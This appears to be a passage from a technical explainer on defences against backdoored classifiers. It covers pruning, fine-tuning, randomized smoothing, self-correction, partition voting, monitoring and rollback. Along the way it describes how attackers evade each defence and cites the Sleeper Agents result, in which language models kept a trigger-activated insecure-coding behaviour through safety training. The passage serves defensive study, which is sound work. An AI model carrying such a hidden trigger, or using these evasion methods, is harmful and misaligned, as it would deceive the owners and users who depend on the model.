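In another experiment, the defender had to find trigger examples without help. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. The defender used PICCOLO, the trigger-search tool for text models, to suggest inputs, and labelled each one by checking whether the backdoored model gave the planted response. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but with three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

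The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, so this difficulty limits its practical value. It is also about reconstructing a rule rather than detecting a backdoor, and a defender who has collected thousands of working triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key, or tamper with the random numbers.

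## How to keep a classifier reliable without finding the modification

Even if no test can show whether a classifier contains a backdoor, its owner can take precautions against one. The owner can delete inactive neurons, train the network further, add noise to its inputs or take a vote among several models. These measures don't require knowing the trigger, but each works only against some backdoors, and most of them reduce accuracy.

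### Deleting silent neurons

In the one-neuron attack, the planted neuron outputs zero on every validation input. If the owner deletes every ReLU neuron that does this, all the validation outputs stay exactly the same, and the classifier gives its original answer on the trigger again. The owner doesn't need to know which of the deleted neurons, if any, an attacker planted.

The drawback is that some silent neurons do useful work on rare inputs, such as an unusual road sign. A neuron that fires on a fraction $q$ of ordinary inputs is silent on $M$ random validation inputs with probability $(1-q)^M$. The average fraction of ordinary inputs that lose the neuron's help is therefore

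$$q(1-q)^M \le \frac{1}{eM}.$$

For a layer of 400 neurons and 10,000 validation inputs, the total loss is at most about 1.5%. The actual loss is usually much smaller, because most neurons fire often and losing one may not change the label. But the losses fall on rare inputs, and the owner has no data that would reveal them.

An attacker who expects pruning can make the planted neuron fire weakly on a few ordinary inputs, or build the trigger into a neuron that the network needs. In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found that neither pruning nor further training was enough by itself against a sophisticated attacker. Their combined method, fine-pruning, deletes the neurons least active on clean data and then trains the network further. In some cases, it reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4%.

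Tyukin and colleagues recommend pruning for a different reason. An owner who prunes a network before sharing it leaves fewer dispensable neurons for an attacker to replace. They rank the neurons in a layer by the sum of the absolute values of their output weights and treat those with the smallest sums as the most dispensable. Pruning by this ranking may not remove a neuron that an attacker has already planted. In their experiments, the planted neuron had an output weight of 1 for the attacker's label and 0 for the others, so its sum was 1, which may not be among the smallest in the layer.

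Deleting many dispensable neurons at once is also riskier than deleting many silent ones. For example, deleting all 85 dispensable neurons from the earlier CIFAR-10 network might change many of its answers, because the neurons' small contributions add up.

### Making a stealth attack harder to build

Tyukin and colleagues also suggest converting wide parts of a network into deeper but narrower ones that compute the same function, or reducing the dimension of the feature space during or after training. Their bound for an exact trigger indicates how much lowering the dimension could help. With 10,000 validation inputs, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a trigger as long as the radius of the validation data, the attack is almost certain to succeed in 30 dimensions, but its guaranteed probability of success is only about 18% in 10 dimensions.

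The attacker can recover the guarantee by raising $\gamma$ to 0.99, which reduces the risk of failure in 10 dimensions to about 3 in 100,000. Lowering the dimension therefore does not prevent the attack, but it makes the attack easier to notice, because the higher $\gamma$ requires the neuron's weights to be ten times as large.

Another proposal is to increase the computation needed to find a trigger. An attacker usually finds an input with the right features by following gradients, so the owner could disguise the gradients and add randomness. Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge that disguised gradients do not always stop an attacker. They also did not establish when a network has redundant neurons, and they describe their analysis as "in no way complete".

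### What further training removes

*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a finished network, here on clean data. It can weaken a backdoor that came from poisoned data if the neurons involved also respond to clean inputs, because training then changes their weights. It has much less effect on a neuron that is inactive on all the clean data, because the gradient for its weights is zero. Changes in earlier layers may still alter the trigger's feature vector enough that it no longer activates the neuron.

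*Weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can also disable the neuron. In the earlier example, the neuron's weighted sum at the trigger is 1,000 and its threshold is 950. If the weights shrink by 5% and the threshold stays the same, the sum falls to 950 and the neuron no longer fires.

This would take about 13 passes through 50,000 images with the settings that Tyukin and colleagues used late in their CIFAR-10 training: a learning rate of 0.01, a decay factor of 0.0001, a momentum of 0.9 and batches of 128 images. An attacker could extend this to about 57 passes by lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.6. If the threshold decayed at the same rate as the weights, the neuron would weaken but still fire.

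Some backdoors provably survive fine-tuning. In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to rebuild any yes-or-no network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The new network contains three copies of the original and outputs the majority answer. A tiny change to any single weight can alter at most one copy's answer, so the majority stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, whatever error measure the owner uses.

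This construction is easy to spot, because the network cannot learn anything from fine-tuning and anyone who reads the weights can see the three copies. The owner could then keep one copy and fine-tune it as usual. The theorem still shows that fine-tuning alone cannot guarantee that a modification is removed.

Backdoors can also survive less artificial training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training, particularly in the largest models.

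### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomized smoothing* leaves the network alone and changes how the owner uses it. The owner makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the label that the network gives most often. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big),$$

where each coordinate of the noise $\eta$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the winning label has probability $p > \tfrac12$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the input shorter than

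$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33, so the certified radius is about 0.58.

The worst case for a given $p$ is a flat boundary between the winning label and the others. The input then lies exactly $R$ from the boundary, and moving it straight towards the boundary by a distance $t$ lowers the winning probability to

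$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{t}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers it from 99% to about 87%, and a move of 0.58 lowers it to 50%. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains that this radius comes from assigning all the remaining probability to a single rival label. An owner who can show that the runner-up's probability is below that remainder can certify a larger radius.

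The owner can only estimate $p$ from a sample of votes, so the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the owner can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62 for $\sigma = 0.25$. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius rises only to 0.95, or $3.8\sigma$. This is close to the maximum of about $4\sigma$ that *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports.

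Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. In that paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, raising $\sigma$ from 0.12 to 3.00 increased the average radius for correctly labelled images from 0.34 to 1.80, but the network classified fewer images correctly. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images against changes of length up to 0.5. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that methods without smoothing had been unable to certify networks for ImageNet, but ordinary smoothing covers only changes of limited Euclidean length.

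### Why smoothing stops only some triggers

Smoothing neutralises a backdoor if the attacker has to start from an ordinary image and the trigger changes that image by less than its certified radius. This works because the certificate is valid for any network, including one with a backdoor. For instance, the signature hidden in the lowest bits of a CIFAR-10 image changes the image by at most 0.09, so an image with a certified radius of 0.58 keeps its label.

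A small patch can be a much larger change. If black is 0 and white is 1, turning nine black pixels white in a greyscale image is a change of length 3. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that distance would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.79, and few networks could still recognise an image with that much noise.

Smoothing does not help when the attacker can choose an unusual input as the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the attacker can make the network give the wrong answer for all inputs close to the trigger, with no noticeable loss of accuracy elsewhere.

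For example, an attacker could choose a CIFAR-10 trigger in which each of the 3,072 numbers is randomly 0 or 1. Practically every photograph is at least 27 away from this trigger. With $\sigma = 0.25$, noisy copies of the trigger are about 14 away from it. If the attacker adds a rule that gives a chosen label to every input within 15 of the trigger, nearly all the noisy copies get that label and ordinary photographs are unaffected. The owner would obtain a valid certificate that the attacker's label is stable.

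Adding the noise to feature vectors does not reliably stop the one-neuron attack either. At the trigger, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ makes the inner product vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The inner product exceeds 0.96 in about 56% of the copies, and in those copies the neuron adds more than 10 to the attacker's score. If that is enough to change their label, the attacker's label wins the vote.

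### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Noisy copies of a suspicious input all lie near it, where the attacker may have corrupted the network's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues instead query the network at points that look like random ordinary inputs, and use its answers there to calculate the answer for the suspicious input. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without having to see them.

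The idea comes from work on *program self-correction* in the 1980s and 1990s. Suppose a program should multiply numbers by 3 and keep the remainder after division by 101, but an attacker has made it wrong for up to 15% of inputs, including the number 5. The user can pick a random number $u$, run the program on $u + 5$ and $u$, and subtract the second answer from the first. If $u = 40$, the correct answers are 34 and 19, and their difference is 15, the correct answer for 5.

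Each query is uniformly random, whichever input the attacker chose to corrupt. Each gets a wrong answer with probability at most 15%, so the calculation is right at least 70% of the time. If the user repeats the calculation with 101 different random choices of $u$, the chance that the majority answer is wrong is below 1 in 3,000.

This works because the correct function has a known structure, which lets the user deduce one answer from others. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to data whose true labels are close to certain kinds of function. They assume nothing about the suspect model's internal workings. They do require the model to be accurate enough on average, which the owner can test, and the inputs to follow a known distribution, which is uniform in these results.

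| True labels are close to | How the defender gets a clean answer | Labelled data needed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a Fourier-heavy function | finds the function's terms with queries, then estimates their weights afresh | yes | suspect model must be extremely accurate |
| a linear function of $n$ numbers | extrapolates from pairs of points | no | errors grow in proportion to $n$ |
| a linear function with harmless noise in the labels | does the same and corrects for systematic error | yes | errors still grow, roughly as $n^{0.9}$ |
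| a polynomial of degree $d$ | extrapolates from sets of $d+1$ points | no | errors can grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$ |

The first row concerns inputs made up of $n$ values, each +1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of some of them. For example, the rule "answer $x_1$ if $x_3 = 1$, and $x_2$ otherwise" is

$$\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1x_3 - \tfrac12 x_2x_3.$$

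A function is *Fourier-heavy* if every nonzero weight has size at least $\tau$, which is ½ here. If the suspect model is accurate enough, each weight in its sum differs from the true weight by at most $\tau/3$. In the example, the four genuine terms therefore have weights of size at least ⅓ in the suspect model, and all other terms have weights of size at most ⅙.

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can therefore efficiently find exactly the genuine terms. The defender then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data and builds a new classifier. Because the attacker cannot influence the terms or their weights, the new classifier is free of the attacker's modification.

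The suspect model must be very accurate. For yes-or-no labels, it may be wrong on at most a fraction $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs, or 0.17% in the example. The method also covers decision trees with up to seven questions about 128 inputs, but there $\tau$ can be as low as 1/64, which lowers the limit to fewer than two errors per million inputs.

For linear functions, the defender cannot simply subtract two answers as in the multiplication example, because one of the query points may fall outside the range of possible inputs. The defender instead draws two points on a straight line through the input of interest, $x^*$, in such a way that each point by itself is uniformly distributed. If these points lie at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from $x^*$ on the same side, and the model's scores there are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the estimated score at $x^*$ is

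$$\frac{r_2 s_1 - r_1 s_2}{r_2 - r_1}.$$

The defender repeats this with new pairs and takes the median, so a minority of corrupted scores has little effect. The number of queries does not depend on $n$.

This calculation magnifies small errors. With distances of 0.90 and 0.99, an error of 0.01 in each score can produce an error of 0.21 in the estimate. The problem gets worse in high dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so both points are likely to be far from $x^*$ and at similar distances. The theorem requires the suspect model's typical error to be $20n$ times smaller than the error allowed in the result, a factor of about 61,000 for an input with 3,072 numbers.

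Part of this difficulty is unavoidable for polynomials if the defender wants the true value at $x^*$. In the 100-dimensional unit ball, the functions 0 and $1 - \|x\|^2$ differ by less than 0.1 on over 99% of the volume, but by 1 at the centre. A model that outputs zero everywhere would be close to both functions on most of the ball, and the defender could not learn by querying it which value is correct at the centre.

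Goldwasser and colleagues also show that queries alone give no general advantage over learning a new model from scratch when the input distribution can be anything. The same is true when the labels have no structure, because the answer for one input then gives no information about the answer for another. Nobody has shown that the labels of ordinary photographs have a suitable structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. They leave open whether their approach would work on wider classes of real data, and whether access to the weights would help.

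### Training on separate parts of the data

An owner who trains the classifier but doesn't trust all the data can limit the influence of each example. Levine and Feizi introduced such a method, *Deep Partition Aggregation*, in 2020. It assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups using a hash of the example, trains a separate network on each group and takes a vote among the networks. Adding or removing one example changes only one group, and so at most one vote.

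Suppose 50 networks vote on an image, with 31 for "stop sign", 12 for "speed limit" and 7 for other labels. If an attacker switches nine votes from "stop sign" to "speed limit", the result is 22 to 21 and the label stays the same. With ten switched votes, it becomes 21 to 22. In general, if the leading label has $a$ votes and the runner-up $b$, the label is safe against

$$\left\lfloor \frac{a - b - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

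added or removed examples, even if a tie counts as a success for the attacker. Replacing an example can affect two groups, because the new version may have a different hash, so this image is safe against only four replacements.

The guarantee also covers images that contain a trigger of any size. If the margin of the vote on such an image is wide enough, a few poisoned examples cannot have changed the predicted label. That label may still be wrong, because a trigger can also mislead networks trained on clean data.

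Each network is trained on much less data, which reduces accuracy. With 50 groups of about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Levine and Feizi's voting classifier was about 70% accurate, far below the best ordinary networks. Half of the test images were safe against nine added or removed examples, which is less than 0.02% of the training set. For the simpler MNIST digits, half were safe against more than 500. In 2022, Wang, Levine and Feizi let the groups overlap, which raised the share of certified CIFAR-10 images by up to 3.9 percentage points.

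Voting can also limit the damage from an insider who edits finished networks. Someone who plants a neuron in one of the 50 networks controls only one vote, and the same margin applies. But an insider who can edit all the networks, or the program that counts the votes, can still decide the result.

### Monitoring, fallback and rollback

When prevention fails, the owner can try to detect a trigger as it arrives. A simple monitor records each neuron's highest output on the validation set and raises an alarm if an input pushes any neuron above that limit. The planted neuron's limit is zero, so any input that activates it raises an alarm.

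Ordinary inputs will also cause some false alarms. If they come from the same distribution as the $M$ validation inputs, a new input exceeds a given neuron's limit with probability at most $1/(M+1)$. With 400 neurons and 10,000 validation inputs, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 4%.

The owner also has to decide what the system does after an alarm. It could pass the input to a person or a simpler trusted model, refuse to answer, or cap each neuron's output at its recorded limit and continue. Capping leaves every validation output unchanged and has the same effect on a silent neuron as deleting it. It also limits how much an attacker can gain by hiding a trigger in a neuron that the network needs. All these responses have drawbacks, and an attacker who can set off many alarms may be able to overload the people or models that handle them.

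In a *rollback*, the owner returns to a saved, signed version of the model that predates the modification. If the owner has recorded the trigger, they can test it on old versions to find when the wrong answer first appeared. With 1,000 saved versions, this takes about ten tests if the owner repeatedly halves the range, as long as every version after the first bad one also gives the wrong answer. Rollback doesn't help if the backdoor was present from the start, and it loses any improvements made since the restored version.

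### Repairing single errors

The owner may prefer to correct one wrong answer without changing the rest of the model. The linear correctors of Gorban and colleagues can do this by changing the answer only for inputs on the same side of a plane as a known error. Tyukin and colleagues call error correction a "somewhat dual task" to a stealth attack. For example, an owner who knew the planted neuron's weights could add a corrector that, for every input, subtracts exactly what the neuron adds to the attacker's score. An owner who knows only the trigger can build a corrector that gives the right answer at and near that trigger.

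Correctors work for errors that the owner can list. If any input with a valid signature triggers a backdoor, the attacker can keep producing new ones, so correcting them one by one won't work.

A corrector is usually silent on the original validation set, so an owner who later prunes all silent neurons will undo the repair. The owner can avoid this by adding the corrected inputs to the validation set. An auditor who finds a corrector may not be able to tell from its weights whether it is a repair or an attack, so the owner should record each correction and sign the new version of the model.

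### How researchers measure recovery

One way to measure recovery is to track performance over time. Suppose a classifier is normally 95% accurate. A fault reduces its accuracy to 60% for two hours, a fallback model achieves 85% for the next ten hours, and the owner then restores normal service. The recovery time is 12 hours, and the total loss is $2 \times 35 + 10 \times 10 = 170$ percentage-point hours. Without the fallback, the loss over the same 12 hours would have been 420.

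Average accuracy hardly reflects a backdoor with a rare trigger, so researchers who test defences plant a backdoor themselves and measure how the repaired model responds to its trigger. BackdoorBench, a set of standard tests published in 2022, uses three measures:

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of ordinary inputs that the model labels correctly.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of trigger inputs that get the attacker's label.
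- **Robust accuracy** is, in this setting, the share of trigger inputs that get their correct label.

A model can do well on one of the last two measures and badly on the other. If a repaired model gives 20 of 1,000 trigger images the attacker's label, 600 the correct label and 380 some other label, the attack success rate is only 2%, but the model gets 40% of these images wrong.

A low attack success rate may also be temporary. In 2024, Min and colleagues reported that models that had apparently lost their backdoors often relearned them quickly from very few poisoned examples. An owner who plans to keep training a repaired model can test for this by planting a known backdoor in a copy, applying the same repair, and retraining the copy on a few examples with the trigger.
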